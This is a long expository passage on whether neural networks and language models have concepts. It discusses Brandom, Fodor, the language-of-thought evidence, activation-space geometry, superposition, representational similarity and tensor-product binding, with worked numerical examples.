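The parrot already responds accurately, so a better detector would not give it a concept. Brandom compares the parrot with a piece of iron, which reliably rusts in damp conditions but does not thereby classify anything as damp. This account also implies that nobody can have just one concept. Sellars argued in 1956 that having even a simple colour concept requires having a whole set of others.

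The weak point of this account is deciding which inferences determine a concept. If every inference counted, two people who disagreed about whether apples are good for the teeth would not share the concept APPLE. If only some count, the theory needs a principled way to select them. Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised another difficulty. Someone may think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking that cows or brown things in general are. The inferences that person draws from BROWN COW are therefore not determined by those drawn from BROWN and COW, although the meaning of the phrase seems to come from its parts.

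Some philosophers think a concept involves both detection and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "abilities view", whose supporters include Brandom. On this view, the concept CAT might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about cats, so a detector would supply part of the concept. According to the encyclopedia, the default view in cognitive science is the rival one, that concepts are mental representations.

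### Fodor's concepts as symbols

Fodor held a strong version of the representational view, on which a concept is a symbol in the language of thought. In his 1998 book on concepts he set out five conditions he called "fallible but not negotiable". Concepts must be particular things in the mind that can act as causes and effects. They must apply to things in the world, correctly or incorrectly. They must be constituents of thoughts, and a thought must get its content from its constituents. Many of them must be learned, and different people must be able to share them.

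A detector easily meets the causal condition, because its activity has both causes and effects. The condition about applying to things is harder to meet, because it brings back the disjunction problem. In Fodor's example, someone who mistakes a cat called Greycat for a meatloaf incorrectly applies the concept MEATLOAF to him. Fodor adds that no particular way of recognising cats is essential to having CAT. A person might fail to notice a cat in good light, with nothing in the way, and still have the concept. So on his view a reliable detector is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a concept.

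A constituent of a thought has to be available to the rules that transform thoughts. Schneider and Katz give the example of a rule that turns any representation of the form (*Q* & *R*) into *Q*. It would turn "apples bruise and tins are heavy" into "apples bruise", and would work equally well on any other pair of claims, because it doesn't depend on what the symbols mean. Schneider and Katz explain the claim as one about how the brain works at a high level of abstraction, so it doesn't imply that there is writing in the brain. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against neural networks rests largely on the requirement that constituents be available to such rules.

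Learning is easier to explain for trained detectors than for the symbols in Fodor's own theory. A mind with BROWN and COW can learn BROWN COW by combining them. But the simplest symbols have no parts to combine, and theories like his have generally treated them as unlearned. If DOORKNOB is one of these symbols, it must be innate, which most people find hard to believe. A network acquires its doorknob detector through training.

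Fodor insisted that concepts be public because psychology depends on it. "Thirsty people seek water" can be true of people in general only if they share the concept WATER. Many researchers would settle for similar concepts, but Fodor thought this only postponed the problem. Suppose two people agree about everything to do with George Washington, except that only one of them thinks he wore false teeth. Their concepts seem similar because they share so many beliefs. But if the shared beliefs are exactly the same, the account relies on the sameness it was meant to replace. If they are only similar, the account has not explained similarity.

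He made the same objection to theories that place concepts in a space of vectors. If two people's concepts of Richard Nixon differ in their position on the dimension of crookedness, both people must already have a dimension that stands for crookedness.

Fodor and Brandom disagree about what detection contributes to having a concept. For Brandom, a response becomes a concept through its inferential connections with other concepts. Fodor thought that someone could in principle have the concept DOG without having ANIMAL. On his account, a mental symbol means *dog* because it has a lawlike causal connection with dogs, which is much closer to detection than to inference. A network's activity could therefore be about apples, because it has the right sort of connection with them, and the network could still lack the concept because that activity is not a symbol that combines with others.

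### Six properties of a language of thought

In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) use experimental psychology to defend the language-of-thought hypothesis. They divide the hypothesis into six properties that researchers can look for separately.

Three of these concern how a representation is put together. A representation has discrete constituents if its parts can be removed separately, like the "red" in "a red dog". It has role-filler independence if a constituent stays the same whatever role it plays, and a role stays the same whatever fills it. "John" is the same word in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of lover is the same in both, though different people fill it. Maps lack full role-filler independence, since moving the marker for a tree also changes its position relative to everything else on the map. A representation has predicate-argument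 structure if it applies a predicate to something, as "John smokes" does, to form a whole that is true or false. A single unit that switched on whenever John smoked would not qualify, because it would have no separate part that represents John.

The other three properties concern what a representation can do and what it can be about. Logical operators are symbols such as NOT, AND, OR and IF, which let a thinker infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A". Inferential promiscuity means that a system can reason with a representation automatically and without relying on a natural language. For example, it could use a perceptual record that an object has gone behind a screen to infer how many objects are there. Abstract content means that a symbol can represent that something is a bottle, for instance, without representing any particular shape or colour.

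Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the six properties form a cluster, so finding some of them in a system makes it more likely that the others are there too. They say that many of the properties, perhaps all, are optional, and that other formats may share some of them. They suggest that evolution would favour the cluster because each property extends what a mind can represent.

An invariant detector that responds to bottles of many shapes has something like abstract content. But filtering and pooling, with training, can produce that invariance without any of the other five properties. So even if the six properties occur together in animal minds, finding one of them in an artificial network may be poor evidence that the network has the rest.

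### Two experiments with adults

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite an experiment that tests whether the mind's record of a visible object contains a category. In experiments of this type, a feature briefly appears on each of two objects on a screen. The features vanish, the objects move, and then a feature appears on one of them. People identify it faster if it appeared on that same object before. Gordon and Irwin (2000) first showed a picture, such as an apple, and later the word "apple". People were still faster when the picture and the word appeared on the same object.

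The benefit did not extend to things that merely go together, such as bread and butter, so association is an unlikely explanation. A detector that responded to both the picture and the word could explain the match between them, but it could not by itself explain the advantage of the same object, which requires the system to attach the category to an individual and follow that individual as it moves. Other studies have found that people sometimes remember a feature correctly but assign it to the wrong object, which suggests that the mind stores features and objects separately.

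Other experiments concern inference. Consider these two arguments:

- All birds fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins fly.
- All birds have feathers. Penguins are birds. So penguins fly.

Both arguments have a false conclusion, but it follows from the premises only in the first. Researchers asked people to judge whether such conclusions were believable and to ignore the logic. People were slower to reject "penguins fly" when it followed from the premises. They were also less confident on problems where logic and belief conflicted. This sensitivity to logic persisted when people had to hold other information in memory, and even when researchers told them to answer at random.

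Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this to show that people register the logical form of an argument automatically. But the valid argument above also mentions flying in its first premise, so a comparison of this kind has to rule out that the repeated word makes the conclusion harder to reject. The participants were also reading sentences, so the results are weaker evidence about thinking without language than experiments on animals or infants would be.

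### Infants and animals

Strict requirements for having concepts may exclude too many thinkers. Brandom connects having concepts with giving and asking for reasons in a language, which no infant or animal does. Anyone who thinks that babies or chimpanzees have concepts will find this requirement too strict, and might wonder why a network should have to meet it. Camp's more lenient proposal requires flexible thinking but not speech. Defenders of the language of thought still require structure, but argue that infants and animals have it.

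Some of their evidence shows little more than good detection. Newborn chicks, for instance, saw a virtual object turn through just over 11 degrees and later recognised it from other viewpoints. That is impressive, but a chick could do it without being able to recombine or infer anything.

A task with four cups gives better evidence of inference than the simpler two-cup version, in which an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that one is empty. Two-year-olds and many animals then choose the other cup. They could be inferring "B" from "A or B" and "not A". But Mody and Carey pointed out in 2016 that a child might merely think "maybe A" and, separately, "maybe B", and drop the first thought on seeing the empty cup.

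In the four-cup task, the experimenter hides one reward in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance. A child who merely thinks "maybe" about each cup separately would have three "maybe" cups left and no reason to prefer the certain one. Children of two and a half, who pass the two-cup task, failed this one. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds passed, and the older children did better. An African grey parrot called Griffin, given a modified version, chose the right cup on nearly every trial, where guessing would have worked a third of the time. Olive baboons had more moderate success.

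Griffin's choices suggest more than a trained response to what the bird could see, since the contents of the chosen cup were hidden. But they do not prove that Griffin has symbols for OR and NOT. A bird would choose in the same way if it kept track of how likely each cup was to hold a reward, and raised its estimate for a cup when the other cup in its pair turned out to be empty.

Experiments with infants use simpler scenes. In a 2018 study, Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed 12-month-olds and adults two objects, such as a snake and a ball, which then went behind a screen. A cup took one of them away without revealing which. When the snake reappeared, viewers could infer that the ball was in the cup. The infants' looking times indicated that they expected the ball. Since other explanations of this are possible, the researchers also compared the infants' pupils and eye movements with the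 adults'. When the adults made the inference, their pupils widened and their eyes moved to the object still hidden, and the infants showed the same pattern.

Susan Carey, whose work is central to this research, remains sceptical that these results show logical reasoning. She and Brian Leahy propose that young children and animals simulate one possibility at a time. A 2021 experiment with chimpanzees gave some evidence against this. A reward was in one of two boxes, and the chimpanzees could pull a rope for each box. If they pulled only one, the other box dropped out of reach. They pulled just one rope when the boxes were transparent but usually pulled both when the boxes were opaque, as if they had both possibilities in mind at once. But when a reward falls through a tube with two exits, chimpanzees and children under four tend to cover only one exit. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that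 seeing an object already in motion may encourage simulation.

The table compares each requirement with what an invariant detector does.

| Requirement | Proponent | Does an invariant detector meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| It can be wrong | Fodor, Dretske | Only if something besides its responses, such as a function, determines what they mean |
| It is usable when the thing is absent | Camp, Shea | No. Activity without the thing is a false alarm |
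| It recombines freely with other concepts | Evans, Camp | No. Its output need not combine with anything |
| It has a role in inference | Sellars, Brandom | No. Accuracy does not supply reasons or conclusions |
| It is a mental cause and effect | Fodor | Yes, if it belongs to a mind |
| It is a constituent of thoughts | Fodor | No |
| It can be learned | Fodor | Yes, if training produced it |
| Different thinkers can share it | Fodor | Unclear, until something settles what each detector represents |
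| It belongs to a system with a cluster of six properties | Quilty-Dunn and colleagues | It has something like abstract content, but not necessarily the other five |

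## Concepts as regions and directions in activation space

An apple detector outputs a single number, high for apples and low for everything else. The layer before it carries much more information, representing each input as a point in its activation space. In a trained network, the point for an apple may lie near those for pears and far from those for hammers. The case that networks contain concepts rests largely on such relations, because they might capture how apples relate to other things, which the detector's output alone cannot.

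### Regions with a prototype at the centre

The philosopher Paul Churchland holds that a concept is a region of activation space. Typical members of a category fall near the centre of its region. The centre is the prototype, and a network recognises something when its activation vector is close enough to a prototype. McCauley (2013) observes in *Brainwork* that much of Churchland's philosophy depends on this "prototype activation model".

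Churchland's model covers explanation as well as classification. *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese paper on his view of theories, gives his example of someone seeing a string sticking out of a bush. If the sight activates the person's mouse prototype, they understand that the string is a mouse's tail. Churchland counts this as a small piece of explanation. He also regards a whole activation space, with all its prototypes, as a conceptual framework. There could be one for faces, one for musical instruments, and one for the heavens with either the Earth or the Sun at the centre. On this view, a scientific theory is also an activation space shaped by learning.

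Prototypes fit the well-known finding that people agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. But people also find some even numbers more typical than others, although closeness to a typical even number doesn't make a number even. Shea (2003) argues in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that networks can show typicality effects without having prototypes, and that prototypes, where they exist, don't determine what a representation is about.

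### Conceptual spaces

The psychologist Roger Shepard had already found that geometry could describe how people perceive similarity. His method, multidimensional scaling, arranges points so that the distances between them match people's judgements of how similar things are. When people judged pairs of colours, the points formed a circle, with the hues in the order of a colour wheel. A single point's coordinates mean nothing on their own, because the whole map can be rotated without changing any distance.

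The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a fuller theory in his 2000 book *Conceptual Spaces*. His dimensions stand for qualities such as hue, brightness or sweetness, and he groups them into domains such as colour and taste. A natural property is a convex region of one domain, which means that if two points are in the region, so is every point on the straight line between them. For example, if two shades are red, the shades between them should be red too. A concept such as APPLE combines regions from several domains, and the importance of each domain varies with the occasion. Taste matters more when someone is eating an apple, and shape matters more when they are stacking apples.

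If every point belongs to its nearest prototype, the resulting regions are convex. With one prototype at (0, 0) and another at (4, 0), the boundary is the straight line *x* = 2. More prototypes add more straight boundaries, and a region that lies on one side of each of them is convex. Gärdenfors's theory starts with dimensions that already have a meaning, but a single unit in a network usually has none. The theory therefore describes a network only if someone can find meaningful dimensions in its activation space.

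### One format for many jobs

Psychologists have proposed prototypes, definitions, relations and miniature theories as rival accounts of concepts, each suited to something people do with them. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can do all these jobs. Distances between vectors account for similarity and typicality, and differences between vectors can account for relations. To complete "apple is to apples as car is to …", one can compute

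**x** = **car** + (**apples** − **apple**)

One way to complete the analogy "apple is to apples as car is to what?" is to subtract the vector for "apple" from the vector for "apples" and add the vector for "car". If the vectors for "apple", "apples" and "car" were (1, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 2), the result would be (4, 3), and the word with the nearest vector should be "cars". The language model word2vec learned vectors for which this approximately works. Researchers have since found flaws in the method, and other geometric models fit people's analogies better.

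Definitions and improvised categories are harder to combine with graded similarity in older theories. Researchers have trained systems to produce a definition from a word's vector and to find the vector that fits a definition. A phrase such as "things to save from a fire" also gets a vector, which a suitable network can use like a word's vector. Piantadosi and colleagues imagine one store of concept vectors, with a different function reading them for each task.

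Theories and procedures need something more like computation. Here they appeal to Church encoding, which uses the workings of one system to copy those of another. A computer without fractions can store ½ as the pair (1, 2) and ⅓ as (1, 3), and add pairs by the rule

(*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*)

The result is (5, 6), which is correct. The first number in the pair (1, 2) is the numerator only because of how the rule uses it, and a vector in a network could likewise get its meaning from what the network does with it.

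The argument shows only that vectors are a suitable format for concepts, not that any existing network has concepts. Piantadosi and colleagues say that no current model covers the full range of human abilities, and list causal reasoning, composition and analogy among the weaknesses. The successes also come from different kinds of model. Some methods for building structures out of vectors start from random vectors, whose distances carry no information about similarity. And if vectors can encode any computation, finding them in a system tells us little until we know which computation the system performs.

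### Meaning from relations among states

A concept vector should also be about something. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, hold that a state's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other internal states (its conceptual role). They are responding to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns to use words by listening in on two people's conversation. Because the octopus has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out, Bender and Koller conclude that it has not learned the meaning of "coconut".

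Piantadosi and Hill reply with the example of postage stamps. A country could make its stamps of glass, or sell them online with nothing to stick on the envelope, and ants might use scents as stamps. We didn't learn the concept from such cases, but we understand them at once because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. If payment changes, as it did when credit cards arrived, our idea of buying a stamp changes too. Piantadosi and Hill therefore treat reference as one optional aspect of conceptual role, important for some concepts but not others.

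Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains such relations because human conceptual roles produced it. A good enough learner might therefore recover some of those roles from text, much as one can work out gravity from the movements of the moon. Piantadosi and Hill cite a model, trained only on text, whose vectors for colour words matched important parts of the geometry of colour. Language models could then link their colour words to real colours after a few examples.

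The colour result supports both sides. The model had learned relations among colours without seeing any, but it still needed examples to connect those relations with actual colours. Defenders of conceptual role also face Brandom's problem of deciding which relations count, since two language models will never have exactly the same ones. But whatever one concludes about the octopus, a language model may well make many of the inferences that Brandom's parrot could not, which makes it a better candidate for having concepts than the parrot.

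### Properties as directions

Researchers who study the inside of language models more often look for directions than for regions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a property as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. If **v** is the activation vector and **d** is a direction of length 1, the strength is the dot product:

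**v** · **d** = *v*₁*d*₁ + *v*₂*d*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*d*ₙ

Suppose the direction for sweetness in a two-unit layer is (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 1) has a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along this direction, while (1, 0.5) has a strength of 1. Neither unit alone represents sweetness. Beckmann and Queloz explain that directions are compatible with regions. In their example, cats score highly for furriness and for pointed ears, so the points for cats form a cluster.

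The main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model in which Anthropic researchers identified millions of features in 2024. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named, described or showed it, and in other languages as well as English. Its strongest responses occurred only when the input referred to or showed the bridge, and it responded weakly to similar things. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model steered every conversation to the bridge and named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Another feature responded to transport links in general, from ferries to wormholes.

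The amplified model wrote about a bridge that no one had mentioned, so the feature was active in the absence of its object and affected the output. But the researchers had forced the feature on, whereas a person who thinks about apples while planning a shopping trip does so for their own reasons. The experiment did not show the model using the feature in that way. It did show that changing the direction's activation changed what the model wrote about, so the direction was not just a pattern that the researchers had read into the data.

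### More directions than units

A layer with *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, far fewer than the number of things a language model has to distinguish. Superposition is the proposal that networks get around this limit by using directions that overlap slightly. For example, two units can hold three directions 120 degrees apart. If a network activates only the first, with strength 1, the strengths along the three are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes the interference. If the network activates the first two together, each with strength 1, the strength along each is only 0.5, so the scheme works best for things that rarely occur together, such as the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics.

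High-dimensional spaces have much more room for nearly perpendicular vectors, though less than is sometimes claimed. In 100 dimensions, at most 113 vectors can all be at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to one another, so the claim Beckmann and Queloz repeat, that 100,000 easily fit, is false. For *N* vectors of length 1 in *n* dimensions, the squares of all the dot products, including each vector's with itself, must add up to at least *N*²/*n*. For 100,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the total is at least 100 million, and the vectors' products with themselves supply only 100,000 of it. The typical product between different vectors must therefore be about 0.1 in size, which puts them nearly six degrees away from a right angle. The limit of 113 follows from the same inequality. The number of vectors that fit grows very quickly with dimension if one accepts a little more overlap. In 10,000 dimensions,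 one could pick a hundred million directions at random and expect every pair to be within five degrees of a right angle.

Recent work has found evidence of directions for more than objects. Beckmann and Queloz cite 2025 work on features for jokes, for requests to summarise, and for whether a model knows about a given person or thing. They also cite studies from the same year in which features failed to generalise to new data or turned out to be statistical artefacts. These failures concern the sparse autoencoder, the tool that finds most such features, so they weaken the evidence for particular directions without refuting the hypothesis. Beckmann and Queloz call superposition a useful working hypothesis that may turn out to be false.

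A single direction cannot represent some properties, such as hue. Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, but moving along a line never leads back to the start. Beckmann and Queloz allow that an angle may encode such a property, while position along a line encodes only its intensity. This preserves the hypothesis but makes it less definite, and "one concept, one direction" becomes at best a rule with exceptions. The exceptions are not evidence for symbols either, since a circle of hues fits well into Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces.

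### Concepts as invariants of the system

*Are Concepts Different from Words?*, a set of course notes from the computer scientist David Bau's lab, goes further and describes concepts as "invariants of the system", internal structures whose functional roles stay the same when the language, phrasing or context changes. The notes compare them to physical laws, which hold in any coordinate system.

A constant role requires more than an invariant response. A unit could respond equally to "small" and "petit" without affecting anything, but a structure with a constant role must have the same effect each time. Anthropic's swap of opposites for synonyms worked in three languages, which is evidence of such a role. Another example is a vector taken from a model as it performs a task such as giving antonyms. Inserting the vector in a different context makes the model perform the same task there.

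Whether an invariant role is enough for a concept depends on the role. For example, a mechanism that always adds a full stop at the end of a sentence plays the same role in every context, but few people would say it has the concept of a sentence. The notes leave the matter open and include a question for students about how they would tell a genuine concept from a spurious correlation.

### Can two networks share a concept?

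If concepts are positions in a space, two networks with different spaces may be unable to share any concepts. Fodor and Lepore pressed this objection against Churchland for most of a decade. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) point out that a position has meaning only relative to axes. If a space of faces had an axis for the owner's weight instead of the width of the nose, distances would no longer predict which faces look alike. Different minds may also have different axes. If you think of Nebraska as a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that mine lacks. Fodor and Lepore say that similarity between concepts in such different spaces is undefined.

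Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing distances instead of coordinates, in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). Imagine two networks that produce these activation vectors:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| pear | (1, 0) | (5, 6) |
| hammer | (0, 3) | (2, 5) |

In both networks, the apple is 1 from the pear and 3 from the hammer, and the pear is √10 (about 3.16) from the hammer. The three points therefore form the same triangle, but in the second network it is rotated by 90 degrees and shifted. This is why the apple has the same first coordinate as the hammer in one network and as the pear in the other. Distances can be compared even when the networks have different numbers of units, because a distance is a single number in a space of any size.

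Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. According to Shea, the networks received the colours in four different encodings, using between 1 and 96 input units, and had from 1 to 10 hidden units. After training, the researchers measured the distance between every pair of samples in each network's hidden layer and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest. They then scored how well the rankings of any two networks matched, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for a perfect mismatch. Networks with at least three hidden units all scored highly against one another, although their weights looked quite different.

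The input layers did not match in this way, so the networks had not merely copied a similarity already present in the encodings. The match was not guaranteed, since other networks that Shea cites learned the same task and may have ended up with quite different arrangements. Neuroscientists who compare a brain with a model also have no way of knowing which unit should correspond to which cell. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) likewise compares patterns of similarity, and the method is now common.

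Fodor and Lepore objected that the axes of a network's activation space stand for neurons, while the axes that matter to meaning stand for properties. They added that similar brain states need not have similar contents. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them might also think that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts would match on the three shared dimensions and still seem very different.

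This objection counts against Churchland's suggestion that one can compare a smaller space with a matching part of a larger one. It is weaker against comparisons that use distances over the whole layer. If the second person's view of rocks affected that layer, it would probably move rocks nearer to animals and further from hammers, and the score would fall. Shea adds that the objection assumes each unit is a dimension of meaning. He proposes instead that clusters of points carry content, and networks with different numbers of units can share these clusters.

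Clusters also help answer another of Fodor and Lepore's objections, that reasoning requires sameness, not just similarity. Being in a coma near death is similar to being dead, but doctors must distinguish the two. Within one network, later layers can respond in the same way to all the points in one cluster and quite differently to those in the next, so the network can still keep similar concepts distinct.

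The Nebraska problem is harder to solve. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that the simulations cannot help Churchland with it, because all the colour networks had learned from the same samples, whereas no two people have the same history. Distances can measure how similar your concept of Nebraska is to mine, provided there are enough other things that we both represent. They do not determine how similar two concepts must be to count as the same, which is a problem only for those who, like Fodor, are not satisfied with degrees of similarity.

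### Do distances fix what the points are about?

A third network could have points for a cup, a saucer and a ladder that form the same triangle, with distances of 1, 3 and √10, and have no point for an apple. Shared distances therefore show that two networks have the same similarity structure, but not what that structure represents. Laakso and Cottrell did not face this problem because they knew which colour sample had produced each point, information that the distances did not provide.

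Structure can still help identify concepts once something else has narrowed the possibilities. If we knew that the points in both networks stood for apples, pears and hammers, we could work out from the distances alone which point was which, because the triangle's sides have different lengths and its corners therefore match in only one way. Piantadosi and Hill mention a large-scale version, in which researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary. The method would fail if the structure were symmetrical. For example, if hues lay at equal intervals around a circle, we could rotate it until red sat where green had been without changing any of the distances.

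In a 1998 passage that Shea quotes, Churchland accepted that a point gets its content from both its position among the other points and its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Fodor and Lepore asked what the position then contributes. If a causal connection with red things can give a dimension its meaning, a causal connection with dogs could give DOG its meaning directly, without a space.

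One answer is that causes alone leave open too many possibilities for what an activation vector represents, as the frog's fly detector showed. Suppose that a pear in a dim kitchen produces the vector that apples usually produce. If that vector's relations to the vectors for other fruits mirror the relations of apples to those fruits, there is some reason to say that it stands for apples and that the network has misrepresented the pear. Townsend (2023) extends Laakso and Cottrell's method to compare the relations among a network's representations with the structure of what they represent. But this answer needs a way to say which relations in the world matter, since apples resemble pears in some respects and cricket balls in others.

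Similar distances between activations are also weak evidence that two systems work alike, because two networks could arrange their inputs in the same way and use the arrangement for different things. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute contradictory findings about brains and image networks to mistaken inferences from similar distances. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes the literature for its many competing measures of similarity.

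Even if a point in activation space is about apples, that does not make it part of a thought. Shea, who defends Laakso and Cottrell's result, says that his theory of clusters does not extend to conceptual representation. The theory also gives no reason to think that the networks it covers are fully compositional.

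## Whether an activation vector can have symbols as parts

The thought that John loves Mary involves the concepts JOHN, LOVES and MARY, and so does the thought that Mary loves John. Written sentences can express both thoughts by putting the same three words in different orders. If a network represents each thought as a single activation vector, it is not obvious that the vector can contain a part for John, since it is only a list of numbers. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn used this difficulty to argue that networks could not replace symbols in a theory of the mind.

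### The 1988 argument

According to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, both sides accept that minds have internal states that represent the world, but they disagree about how those states relate to one another. In a network, as the paper describes it, the only relation between representations is that one can excite or inhibit another. In what the paper calls a Classical system, one representation can also be part of another, and the system's operations depend on those parts.

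Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two small machines that infer "A" from "A and B". In the network, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes "P". The expression "A&B" on the tape contains an "A", but in the network only the node's label does, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped the labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading the node over many units makes no difference, because the units are parts of the pattern but are not themselves representations.

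Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Constituents explain it, because the two thoughts then have the same parts in different places.
4. Excitation and inhibition do not explain it, because a network could have a node for either thought without having one for the other.
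5. So mental representations have constituents, and the mind is not a network of the kind described.

To show that language is systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who has learned English from a phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can say the other. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, thought must be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expect that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question, but they are prepared to bet on it.

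The explanation by constituents works like a grammar. Suppose a sentence can be made from a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a verb, then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences. The words must also mean the same in both. This is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Idioms lack it, so knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

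However, constituents alone do not guarantee systematicity. A grammar could have one class of nouns for subjects and another for objects, with "John" only in the first. It would use symbols but could not express that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn must also assume that "John" and "girl" belong to the same class, so an arrangement that allows systematicity needs explaining in a symbol system as well as in a network.

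A network could represent who does what by having one unit for John as the lover and another for the girl as the loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the unit for John as the lover would then be no more related to a unit for John as the loved than to a unit for having a handle. Nothing would explain why a mind that had one of the two units for John also had the other.

They accept that a network could have real constituents and operations that depend on them. But they say it would be a symbol system that happened to run on a network, as another might run on transistors. The network would then explain how the brain implements the mind's symbols, but would not replace them. So networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the kind of system their defenders meant them to replace.

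### A gap in the argument

In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the philosopher Eric Lormand (1991) defends the argument against two quick replies before finding a gap in it. One reply is that there is nothing to explain, because the ability to recombine is part of what we mean by thought, as Evans's Generality Constraint suggests, and a creature without it isn't thinking. Lormand answers by inventing "pseudothoughts", which are just like thoughts except that they do not recombine. People have a great many thoughts and apparently no pseudothoughts, and a theory still has to explain why.

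Another reply is that evolution may have supplied the related states. That could work for an insect with just four thoughts (that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near), because each could be innate. Humans have far too many thoughts for this, and their thoughts vary too much from person to person.

The gap concerns patterns spread over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn say in a footnote that such patterns change nothing relevant. Lormand agrees if each thought has its own group of units, because a network could then have one group without having another. But different patterns can use the same units, so a layer that can hold a pattern for "John loves Mary" already has all the units it needs for "Mary loves John". The network must still be set up so that if it can produce one pattern, it can also produce the other. Lormand calls this a programming problem, and Fodor and Pylyshyn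 gave no reason to think it can't be solved in general.

### Why addition is not enough

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them. If the vector for John is (1, 2) and the vector for Mary is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Adding a vector for the agent (the one who loves) and another for the patient (the one who is loved) doesn't help. If these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the total is (5, 4) in both cases. It indicates that there is an agent, but not whether the agent is John or Mary.

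Subtraction raises a different problem, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky illustrated with coffee. According to Lormand, Smolensky took a pattern of units for a cup with coffee and removed the units for an empty cup. The remaining units stood for things like hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain, so they represented coffee as it is in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would have left units for burnt-smelling granules, and starting from a tree would have left units for brown beans hanging in the air. Smolensky concluded that such patterns have constituents only approximately, and that the various patterns for coffee share a family resemblance.

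Lormand thinks Smolensky mislabelled the patterns. A pattern made of units for hot brown liquid and a burnt smell represents hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, and does so in any context. To represent coffee, the network would also need some way to represent the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff. If Lormand is right, the example contains recurring parts, but COFFEE is not one of them.

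### Binding with tensor products

Smolensky's better-known proposal uses the same vector for John in every thought and binds it to a vector for the role he plays. Binding multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second and arranges the results in a grid, called the tensor product. Binding John (1, 2) to the agent role (1, 0) gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Binding Mary (3, 1) to the patient role (0, 1) gives rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding the two grids gives rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), which represent "John loves Mary". The same steps for "Mary loves John" give rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two thoughts have different representations.

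To find out who the agent is, one multiplies the grid by the agent vector. Each row's first number is multiplied by 1 and its second by 0, and the results are added:

(1 × 1 + 3 × 0, 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 2)

This is John. The patient vector (0, 1) picks out (3, 1), which is Mary.

The example leaves out "loves", which would need a third role. Exact recovery is possible as long as no role vector is a mixture of the others, so three roles need vectors of at least three numbers. The size of a grid is the product of the lengths of its two vectors, so with a thousand numbers for each person or thing and ten for each role, every thought takes ten thousand numbers. The grid form is only a convenience, because a layer can hold the same numbers as one long list.

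Tensor products are a general answer to Lormand's programming problem. A network that uses them to represent "John loves Mary" has vectors for John, Mary and both roles, and it combines them by a rule that works for any person in any role. The same vectors and rule are enough to represent "Mary loves John".

### Whether the parts are really there

John's vector is easy to see in the grid with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) because it is the left-hand column. If the agent role is instead (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1), neither column of the grid is John's vector. The table shows both versions.

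| | Agent (1, 0), patient (0, 1) | Agent (1, 1), patient (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) | rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Mary as patient | rows (0, 3) and (0, 1) | rows (3, −3) and (1, −1) |
| John loves Mary | rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) | rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) | rows (4, 2) and (3, −1) |

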